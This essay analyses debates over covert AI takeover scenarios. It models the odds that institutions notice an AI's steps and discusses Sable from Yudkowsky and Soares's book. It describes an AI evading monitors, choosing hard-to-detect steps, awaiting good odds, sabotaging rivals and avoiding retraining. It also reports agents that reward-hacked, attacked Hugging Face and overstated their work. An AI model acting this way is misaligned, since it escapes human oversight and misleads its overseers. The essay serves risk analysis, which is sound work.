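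Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, mainly objects to how Sable becomes dangerous. In the book, Galvanic uses "parallel scaling", an invented technique that makes a model much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander calls this a "deus ex machina". He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but the book never justifies it, and it happens to produce the scenario the book predicts, in which one AI suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. Alexander expects several competing AIs to improve gradually over some years.

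Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book's whole case depends on a jump of this kind. If AIs improve gradually, people should have many chances to catch them misbehaving while they are still too weak to win. Collier later conceded on LessWrong that she had gone too far in saying the book needed a full intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with the ability and the desire to escape. Other reviewers had the same difficulty, according to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question a reader posted on the forum.

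Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost. He also says that people in the story do have a chance to notice. The book considers what might happen if the company did raise the alarm. The president might be persuaded to be cautious, but foreign spies could then steal a copy of the AI and someone more reckless could run it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion added that, according to the book, AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and that Sable, the AI in the story, is only the first to act on such thoughts successfully.

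Harms is right that the story doesn't need an intelligence explosion. But the size of the jump in capability still matters to the charge that the takeover needs flawless execution, because it determines how many weaker, clumsier versions of Sable there were for people to catch first. If the jump is small, a defender of the story has to explain why people caught those versions and carried on. In one ending of *AI 2027*, people carry on after such a discovery because they fear falling behind China.

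### The chance of getting through every step

The simplest version of the charge treats a takeover as a series of *n* steps. If people notice each step with probability *p*, and noticing one of them is enough to stop the AI, then

chance of getting through every step = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a covert takeover takes 50 steps and institutions have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice none is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI.

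Noticing a step does not always stop the AI, however. Let *s* be the probability that noticing leads to an effective response. The formula becomes

chance of getting through every step = (1 − *ps*)^*n*

If *s* is 0.2, the AI's chance of success rises from 8 percent to about 61 percent, even though people still notice at least one step 92 percent of the time. Somebody would have noticed at least one step in about seven out of eight successful takeovers.

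The table shows how the result changes with other illustrative inputs.

| Chance that people notice a step | 10 steps, *s* = 1 | 10 steps, *s* = 0.2 | 50 steps, *s* = 1 | 50 steps, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 61% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 8% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% | 0.001% | 13% |

A takeover needs flawless execution only if every mistake is fatal. Sable's execution is not flawless, since intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks, but Sable survives because they blame human hackers.

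It is hard to say what counts as a step. Buying 2,000 chips could be one step or fifty, depending on whether one counts the order or each payment and delivery. Dividing a purchase into smaller steps raises *n*, but it should also lower *p*, since smaller steps are harder to notice. A skeptic therefore can't add steps and keep *p* at 5 percent.

Most of the evidence about human wrongdoing concerns whole schemes rather than individual steps. Dyck and colleagues estimated that a fraud at a large public company has about a one in three chance of coming to light. If hiding such a fraud took fifty equally risky steps, the chance of exposure at each would be only about 0.8 percent. A 5 percent chance of exposure for a single forged invoice therefore seems high.

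But a takeover might require several deceptions, each about as hard to hide as a corporate fraud. An AI would then succeed in hiding all of them about 13 percent of the time if there were five, and less than 2 percent if there were ten. Five seems a reasonable count for Sable, which has to hide its thefts, its chips, its false identities, its sabotage and the origin of its virus. The charge is therefore strong even at the detection rates institutions have achieved, provided that exposing one deception would expose the rest. That condition is doubtful for Sable, because a company that discovered a theft could recover its money without finding the thief.

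### Detectors that fail together

The formulas also assume that the chances of noticing are independent, which matters a great deal here, as it does with rival AIs. If five institutions each have a 10 percent chance of noticing a theft, the chance that at least one notices is about 41 percent if they are independent, but only 10 percent if they all miss the same thefts.

Real institutions are probably somewhere in between. A bank and a cloud company look at different records, but both might accept the same forged identity. Madoff's reputation created a similar blind spot for many investors.

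One discovery can also lead to others, which supports the skeptics' case. Exposed fraud roughly tripled among Arthur Andersen's former clients once people had reason to suspect them, and the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to find the Medicare breach. Such links don't make the first discovery more likely, but they make it much more damaging to the AI. This depends on investigators recognizing that an AI was responsible, because police who think they have caught a gang won't look for other copies of an AI.

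### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of calculation, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying these gives a little under 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Even odds at the last two would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent.

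Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's view that people commonly make three mistakes when they estimate the chance of an outcome by dividing it into stages. They estimate the chance of a late stage as things look now, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so anything will look unlikely if they divide it into enough stages.

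The first mistake matters most for a covert takeover. Van Gelder (2016) points out in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Trump's chance at the sixth stage might well be much higher than 50 percent if he had already passed five. Similarly, an AI that has already got through forty steps unnoticed is probably either good at hiding or not watched very closely, and either would help it with the next ten.

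Uncertainty about how good the detectors are raises the AI's estimated chance of success. Suppose, in the earlier example, that we don't know whether institutions notice 1 percent of the AI's steps or 9 percent, and consider the two equally likely. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of fifty unnoticed steps is now the average of 0.99⁵⁰ and 0.91⁵⁰, which is about 31 percent, or four times the earlier 8 percent. If the AI gets through the first 25 steps unnoticed, we should be about 89 percent confident that institutions notice only 1 percent of its steps, and the risk at its next step falls to about 2 percent.

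Yudkowsky goes further and calls multiplying stages a "doomed methodology", which seems too strong. Kaufman replies that businesses do it all the time, for example to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and that it works better for them than guessing the final number. He agrees that it's hard to imagine a surprising world fully enough to estimate what would happen next in it. But the multiplication is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages into account, so the fallacy is a reason to choose the probabilities carefully.

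A recent dispute over AI risk shows how difficult that is. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided an AI catastrophe into five stages. He gave a 90 percent chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training would leave them dangerously misaligned, a 30 percent chance that better methods would fail too, a 40 percent chance that people would not shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it could defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe. He said each estimate took the earlier stages into account.

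In a separate essay, Harms argues that Bentham's Bulldog did not fully account for earlier failures when estimating the odds at later stages. For example, Bentham's Bulldog cites reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good behavior, as a reason for hope at the third stage, but that stage assumes such training has already failed. Harms also shows that multiplying probabilities can just as easily produce alarming answers. If someone gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of extinction over the century would be 63 percent.

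Harms then multiplies stages himself to argue that a near miss might not save us. The AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, unite to stop it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each stage has an 80 percent chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. This argument is open to Yudkowsky's objections too, since people who had united against an AI and beaten it would be more likely to agree on a ban. But Harms is right that an effective response has several stages. If *s* were a third, the AI in the fifty-step example would succeed about 43 percent of the time. A third may be too low for *s*, because people could stop one AI without banning the technology for good.

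Alexander thinks it's reasonable to object that the case for AI danger chains together many uncertain assumptions, but he finds it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the worst outcome within a decade. The 8 percent in the fifty-step example is the chance that an attempt succeeds once an AI has started, so it isn't comparable to his estimate. A skeptic who established that 8 percent figure would show only that an attempted takeover would probably fail, which is not very reassuring if there may be several attempts.

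### Alternative routes and safer steps

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, that they tried to show that Sable has many options and the story follows one of them. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI must succeed at every step. If a bank blocks one transfer, Sable can try another bank or steal cryptocurrency.

Suppose that an AI needs ten things, such as money, chips and a place to house them, and that each attempt to get one works half the time. If there is only one way to get each, the AI gets all ten about 0.1 percent of the time. If there are three ways to get each, it gets all ten about 26 percent of the time. But every attempt, including a failed one, is another chance to be noticed. If people notice 5 percent of attempts, an AI with three ways to get each thing gets all ten unnoticed only about 12 percent of the time.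 Having alternatives therefore helps an AI recover from failed attempts much more than it helps it avoid being noticed.

Counting routes can also exaggerate the danger, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If ten routes to a takeover each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one works. But most of the routes people describe require a lot of computing power and some human help. If the hard part for an AI is getting those without being caught, the chance that at least one route works might not be much above 10 percent.

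An AI can also choose which steps to take. According to Alexander, Sable doesn't release a virus that kills everyone, because nobody would then maintain its data centers. It also puts off making itself fully superintelligent, because it isn't sure its successor would share its goals. If half the steps available to an AI carried a 1 percent risk of being stopped and the other half a 9 percent risk, an AI that chose fifty at random would complete them all about 8 percent of the time. One that could identify the safer steps and took only those would complete all fifty about 61 percent of the time.

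An AI might not be able to tell which steps are safe. People who notice something suspicious often don't tell the suspect, and a bank that reports a customer isn't allowed to. An AI might therefore take a dozen steps that it believed were safe while investigators were already building a case. Some goals may also be impossible to reach without taking risky steps. Collier says that biologists she has spoken to are very skeptical that an AI could design weapons like Sable's without many rounds of real experiments, which would take a long time to set up. An AI that needed two years of laboratory work could choose where to do it, but would still risk being noticed there.

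The most cautious AI would do nothing until its chances were good. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the book's claim that thousands of superhuman AIs could all be waiting for "a calculated day" when a change of strategy would succeed. If AIs behave like that, the 8 percent figure is a poor guide to how attempts would turn out, because no AI would make an attempt with such poor odds.

This does little to weaken the skeptics' case, because the risk of getting caught can prevent a takeover by keeping an AI from attempting one. Banks and cloud companies can deter an AI without ever catching one, as they do with many human criminals. This protection would last only until the AI's chances of success improved or people gave it the power it sought.

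### One story among many

Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that anyone could find implausible details in any story they told.

The reply works only for details that the ending doesn't depend on. It doesn't matter whether Sable gets its money from blackmail or freelance work, as long as it could get enough from one. Parallel scaling is harder to replace, because it explains why nobody caught a weaker Sable. The video channel AI in Context retold the story with an AI more like today's systems, partly because the book gives Sable abilities that current models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. A storyteller can change some of the technology and keep much of the plot, but this doesn't show that the ending would still be likely, since the storyteller also decides what everyone else notices.

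Sable also has no equal in the story. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* defends this by saying that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, and ChatGPT were basically alone in their class when they came out. It adds that small differences can have large effects. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if it produces 1.02.

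These examples make a temporary lead plausible. But Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots about four months after ChatGPT, and Sable's takeover lasts three years. To stay ahead that long, Sable has to sabotage its rivals for months, which gives their engineers a reason to investigate. The assumed lead therefore means fewer possible witnesses at the beginning, but the sabotage needed to keep it creates others later.

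### Repeated attempts

A defender of the scenario could accept that each attempt has only an 8 percent chance of success and reply that there will be many attempts. If ten AIs each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 55 percent. But repeated attempts would give up most of the secrecy. If all ten took place, about nine would fail, and people would know about those failures because the attempts failed by being caught. Even if the attempts stopped after the first success, there would be six or seven failures on average.

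Repeated attempts help the AIs only if people don't learn enough from the failures. The next table starts with the same fifty steps and 5 percent chance of being stopped at each, then changes that chance after every failed attempt. The changes are illustrative too.

| Chance of being stopped at each step, after each failed attempt | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 55% |
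| Rises by 1 percentage point | 17% |
| Falls by half a percentage point | 99% |

The second row describes a world where people learn from each failure. In the third, AIs improve faster than the people watching them, and by the tenth attempt the risk at each step is only 0.5 percent. A later AI might be more capable in any case, and could read about how earlier ones failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like what the third row describes. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that a superintelligence would not make "clumsy mistakes" that let people shut it down. Any attempt that visibly failed would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against the next weapon.

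They also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure even if they wanted to. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them. AI developers can't trace bad behavior to a particular part of a model, so they retrain the model until it misbehaves less often. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 partly supports this, since its agents soon had a new message board after the company fixed the faults it knew about.

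But people can become better at catching an AI without understanding why it misbehaves, just as a bank doesn't need to know why someone committed fraud to add a check that would have stopped it. Hugging Face, for example, improved its alerts after the attack.

Harms argues more carefully in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a failed attempt by a weaker AI might give people useful information, but not experience with an AI strong enough to win. He compares the situation to an asteroid found so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, though knowledge from earlier spaceflights would help them.

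Collier answers that no single level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. If she's right, each AI that gets caught could make a takeover harder for the next one, even if the next one is more capable. Harms's asteroid has no such range, because it doesn't become easier or harder to deflect in response to what people do.

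This reply also fits badly with the idea of an AI that waits for good odds. Ten attempts, each with an 8 percent chance of success, would have to come from AIs that are reckless or bad at estimating their chances. Their failures would make a takeover harder for a patient AI, since each one would put people on guard before the patient AI was ready to act.

### The numbers in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their arguments suggest, and can both accept that somebody would notice something during a slow takeover. *Contra Collier on IABIED* accepts that people will have chances to notice warning signs, and says that developers are already seeing a steady trickle of them. Kraus and Collier do not claim that institutions would certainly stop a misaligned AI.

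These writers disagree more about how much warning people would get before an AI became very hard to stop. Collier and Alexander expect years of weaker AIs, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead as sudden as Sable's is realistic. They also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other visible disruptions could alarm the public long before a superintelligence exists, and that governments might then act. But Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

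This second disagreement is mostly about *s* in the formula, and it can matter as much as any disagreement about detection. If the AI needs fifty steps and institutions have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the AI's chance of success from 61 percent to 28 percent. With *s* at 0.2, institutions would have to notice two and a half times as many steps to get the same result.

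## Whether covert takeover scenarios can be disproved

The two sides could settle much of this by measuring how often institutions notice problems and how often they then respond effectively. Critics who call covert takeover scenarios unfalsifiable argue that such measurements would change nothing, because people who believe in these scenarios can explain any result, including a complete lack of evidence.

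Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They agree that demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But they think a theory about how companies train AI should also predict something about the AIs that companies train today. They call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligences will do "functionally unfalsifiable", because nobody can test it until it is too late to use the answer.

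The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about what it wants, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object that one could say something similar about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies look the same either way. Without specific evidence of a plot, people rightly assume she is generous.

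The analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hidden malice, but it leaves out the fact that AIs are trained to act friendly. If the office paid the baker for every batch, her baking would be weaker evidence that she liked her colleagues, but they would still have no reason to suspect poison. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that an AI's goals would be bad.

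Most of the essay is about that separate argument, and much of it matters little here. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals alien to ours, and cite cases of AIs blackmailing people, cheating and flattering. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human failings. But an AI with human failings could also have reason to hide what it was doing, as Madoff did. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

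The demand for early predictions and the complaint about good behavior both apply to covert takeover. The essay also argues that AIs will spend a long time between being harmless and being overwhelmingly powerful. Microsoft is already in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. If AIs pass through that stage, people should see some of them resist control and fail.

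The three founders of Mechanize wrote the essay. Their company's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a financial interest in the answer. One forum reader found it hard to read them in good faith for that reason. Barnett replied that he had argued for these views in public since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Another reader noted that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, which he might lose if he decided that AI was safe. Yudkowsky answered the point about money but not the one about falsifiability. He wrote that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, from building AI to making it safe and later from technical research to warning the public. He can evidently change his mind, although both changes were toward greater concern.

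### What silence shows about the present

The claim that an AI may be hiding its intentions could mean that one is secretly taking over now, or that a future one could. Barnett and colleagues move between these claims. They imagine today's AIs hiding a plan to kill everyone across millions of conversations, and call this implausible because nobody has specific evidence for it. That reasonably answers the claim about the present, but Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting how AIs that nobody has built yet will behave.

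Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much silence should count against a takeover that is already under way. Suppose that its probability is 1 percent before anyone considers what institutions have seen. Let *d* be the chance that they would have seen something by now if it were happening, and assume that they would see nothing if it were not. Then

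probability of a takeover, given silence = 0.01 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − *d*) + 0.99]

If *d* is 80 percent, this is 0.002 ÷ 0.992, or about 0.2 percent. The table gives the results for other values.

| Chance that institutions would have seen something | Probability of a takeover after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 33% (the estimate for corporate fraud) | 0.67% |
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

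In the first row, institutions would have seen nothing even during a takeover, so the lack of any detection is not evidence for or against one. Anyone who gives a perfectly hidden takeover a 1 percent chance must have got that figure from some other argument.

Silence can never raise the probability of a takeover, because silence is at least as likely without a takeover as with one. In the 80 percent example, there is a 0.8 percent chance of a discovery that would make the takeover certain, and a 99.2 percent chance of silence that would lower its probability to 0.2 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average to the original 1 percent. If a discovery would increase someone's fear, the lack of one has to reduce it at least a little. Someone who takes bad behavior as evidence of bad goals, and good behavior as evidence of clever concealment, breaks this rule.

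A few months of silence, however, are only weak evidence against a takeover, since skilled human intruders often stay hidden that long. If institutions had a constant monthly chance of noticing a takeover, adding up to 80 percent over three years, one month of silence after its supposed start would lower the probability of a takeover only from 1 percent to 0.96 percent. A year of silence would lower it to 0.59 percent.

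The unauthorized AI actions of 2026 are ambiguous signs of a takeover. Suppose that such signs have an 80 percent chance of appearing during a takeover and a 50 percent chance of appearing anyway. Seeing them would raise the probability of a takeover from 1 percent to only about 1.6 percent, because they would often appear without one. Not seeing them would lower it to 0.4 percent.

All of this depends on the 1 percent, which is just an example. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post replying to the essay, suggests that people's estimates of AI risk mostly reflect the probability they started with. A starting probability is easy to choose for the cookies, because people have shared food at work countless times and almost never poisoned anyone. There is no such record for AIs more capable than people. Skeptics start from the history of other technologies, which people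 made safe by testing and correcting them, while Yudkowsky and Soares think this history is a poor guide to something smarter than its makers.

Even some of the essay's critics, though, would assign a low probability to a takeover now. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on LessWrong, writes that no known AI model could take over or exist independently of people.

### Why defenders expect few early attempts

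Someone who defends the covert takeover scenario can accept that no AI is taking over now and still believe that a later one could, because the absence of a takeover today does not show that one is impossible.

Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, though Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots. S.K. replies that a current model would gain nothing by destroying humanity, and that AIs may not bother to try until they know they can escape or take over. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical instead of empirical, because there are good reasons to think the behavior in question won't appear until AIs are very capable.

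These are fair explanations for the lack of attempts. But if a theory predicts no attempts yet, and a skeptical theory predicts the same, the absence of attempts gives no real support to either. To learn anything, both sides need to look for something on which their predictions differ.

There should be signs that people can check for well before a takeover. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where a telescope should find it next month. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare the AI to the chess program Stockfish, because a human player can be sure of losing to it without knowing what moves it will make. But a spectator could still check halfway through the game whether Stockfish was ahead.

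S.K.'s more useful answer cites *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows several generations of AI. Agent-2 is still aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned, but nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning. People discover the problem only when Agent-4 starts working against them. *AI 2027* concedes that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

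People can check that condition without waiting for a takeover. The evidence so far favors the optimistic version, since OpenAI's agents were fairly open in their written reasoning in July 2026. It would favor the pessimistic version if developers adopted models whose reasoning nobody could read, or if models' written reasoning stopped matching their actions.

*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes an older version of the charge of unfalsifiability, that whenever someone rules out one route to extinction, "a new one will pop up". The reply points to Carlsmith's report, which divides the case for AI risk into explicit premises. If someone showed that one of those premises was probably false, Carlsmith's final probability would have to fall, whatever route the AI might take.

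The same reply says that enough evidence could in principle change people's minds about an unfalsifiable claim. This is right if "unfalsifiable" means that no single observation could disprove the claim. Many small observations can still make it much less likely, as repeated silence does when *d* is above zero. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore weakens a confident prediction that everyone will die more than it weakens the claim that a covert takeover could happen. S.K. argues that the weaker claim is enough to justify caution, because even a 20 percent chance of genocide would be a good reason not to build a superintelligence.

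### Predictions that could fail before a takeover

The next table lists questions that people could answer before any AI is capable of a takeover. No single answer would settle the dispute, but each should shift a reasonable person's view one way or the other.

| Question | Result that counts against covert takeover scenarios | Result that counts against the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI models hide what they do? | Monitors catch more capable models at least as often as weaker ones | Monitors miss more with each new generation |
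| Do they hide things without instructions to do so? | Reliable methods for reading models' internal signals find no hidden goals | The same methods find goals that good behavior had concealed |
| Do institutions notice? | Most organizations that an AI enters notice on their own | Most learn about it from the AI's developer |
| Do investigators recognize an AI acting on its own? | They usually do so within days, from their own records | They usually blame people until a developer comes forward |
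| Does noticing lead to an effective response? | Companies fix the problem and it stays fixed | Companies carry on, or the problem keeps returning |

Researchers can measure fairly directly how well a model can hide what it is doing. They can give it a harmless secret task to carry out during its ordinary work, then count how often a monitor misses it. If the monitor missed 2 percent, 10 percent and then 40 percent of these tasks across three successive models, skeptics who rely on monitoring would have to explain why they expect the trend to stop. If the figure stayed at 2 percent while the models improved at everything else, defenders of the takeover scenario would have to explain how an AI like Sable could become so good at hiding.

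A weak model would lack the skill to pretend to be bad at hiding. The timing argument therefore also applies to a defender's possible objection that the models were only pretending, unless that skill appears very suddenly.

It is hard to tell whether models want to hide something, partly because they can sometimes recognize a test. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* suggests that researchers might refute the claim that well-behaved models are secretly deceptive by fully solving mechanistic interpretability, which means understanding how a model thinks from its internal workings. The post calls this a very high bar and adds that a defender of the claim could still say that future AIs will be very different.

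Even a partial test for hidden goals would be useful. One team could train models with hidden goals and ask another team to find them. If the second team's method reliably found the planted goals but found none in ordinary models, it would be much harder to argue that the ordinary models were only pretending to have no hidden goals. A defender of the takeover scenario who dismissed this result and offered no other test could fairly be accused of making the scenario impossible to disprove.

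A successful prediction also counts for little if everyone made it. Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting how today's AIs misbehave, because researchers had seen such behavior before MIRI existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for riding toward its goal and no penalty for riding away.

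The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, which is an example of "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks from AI, so the agents' motive isn't evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view over theirs. A better test would be whether an AI does something skeptics don't expect, such as spending months hiding from people to pursue a goal unrelated to its work.

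The attack fits less well with the essay's claim that AI models become more controllable as companies release them, observe problems and fix them. OpenAI's fixes in early July stopped its agents only briefly. But this was one failure over a few days, and the claim is about the whole period from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

How often institutions notice may be the easiest question to settle, now that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. If skeptics predicted that 70 percent of such organizations had noticed on their own, and defenders predicted 20 percent, researchers could test the predictions by asking ten of them. Finding that three had noticed would be about 22 times as likely under the defenders' figure as under the skeptics', while finding that five had noticed would be about four times as likely under the skeptics' figure. Even a small sample could be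 informative, provided that the cases were independent and the organizations answered honestly.

We would probably learn more from a low detection rate than from a high one. The agents of 2026 rarely tried to deceive people, so an organization that missed them would probably also miss an AI that was hiding, but one that caught them might still miss it. Skeptics could answer that a takeover would leave many more traces than a single break-in, and they would need to say how many more.

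Defenders also predict how people will respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that it is "quite plausible" that no such event will lead to an appropriate response. This is too vague as a prediction, because a strong response would not contradict it. It would be easier to test a prediction that, for example, governments will pass no binding rules within a year of an AI causing a major disaster.

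Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". This claim could become true by definition if they decided after every failed attempt that the AI responsible had not been a superintelligence. To avoid that, someone would have to measure an AI's abilities before it failed. If an AI that outperformed experts at hacking, planning and persuasion still made clumsy attempts to seize power, that would be evidence against the claim.

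### What would change a skeptic's mind

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* largely agrees with the unfalsifiability charge, but notes that skeptics have a similar problem. Some think AIs will be easy to align, and others think people could control a misaligned AI. If events refuted one of these views, a skeptic could switch to the other. Both groups expect people to make AI safe by testing and correcting it, even if nobody can yet say which methods will work.

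The claim that somebody would notice a takeover is also hard to disprove as it stands. A skeptic can count every exposed fraud, including Madoff's, as a success for institutions, and nobody can show her the frauds that are still hidden. She could even count the Medicare breach, because it eventually became public.

To make the claim testable, she would have to say who would notice and by when. She might predict that most organizations will detect an AI's break-in within 90 days without help from its developer. The attack on Hugging Face would support that prediction, and the Medicare breach would count against it unless it turned out that someone there had noticed. She might also say in advance which discovery would worry her, such as an AI that had rented computers under a false identity for a year and was found only by accident.

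The commenter who defended logical arguments under Barnett and colleagues' essay complained that when researchers demonstrate deceptive behavior in an experiment, skeptics dismiss it because the researchers induced it or the setting was artificial. That objection is sometimes good, because an experiment in which researchers tell a model to deceive people shows that it can, not that it would do so on its own. But if skeptics reject experiments as artificial, and real incidents because they were not takeover attempts, then only an actual takeover may provide evidence they would accept.

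Some apparent tests would not distinguish between the two sides. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues that current models are already misaligned, for instance because they exaggerate how well they have done their work. The forum post discusses his argument but attributes the exaggeration mainly to limited ability, and predicts that it will lessen as models get better at judging their own work. Greenblatt also expects today's failures to go away soon, though he does not expect the same of future models' failures. If the exaggeration disappears, that will be consistent with both views. If it continues in models that are clearly able to judge their own work, however, the post's explanation will have failed.
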